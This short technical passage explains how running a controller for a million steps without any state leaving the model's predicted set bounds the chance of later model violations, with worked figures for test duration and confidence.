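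A physical test can check the model without waiting for an accident. At every step, the controller records whether the real next state lies in the set $T(s,a)$ that the model predicts. If a million steps all stay inside, the chance that any later step falls outside is below about 3 in a million with 95% confidence, as long as later conditions resemble those of the test. At 100 steps per second, a million steps take less than three hours. The chance that a 5,000-step run leaves the model is then at most about 1.5%. Lowering that bound to 0.01% would take about 17 days of continuous running with no step outside the predicted set.
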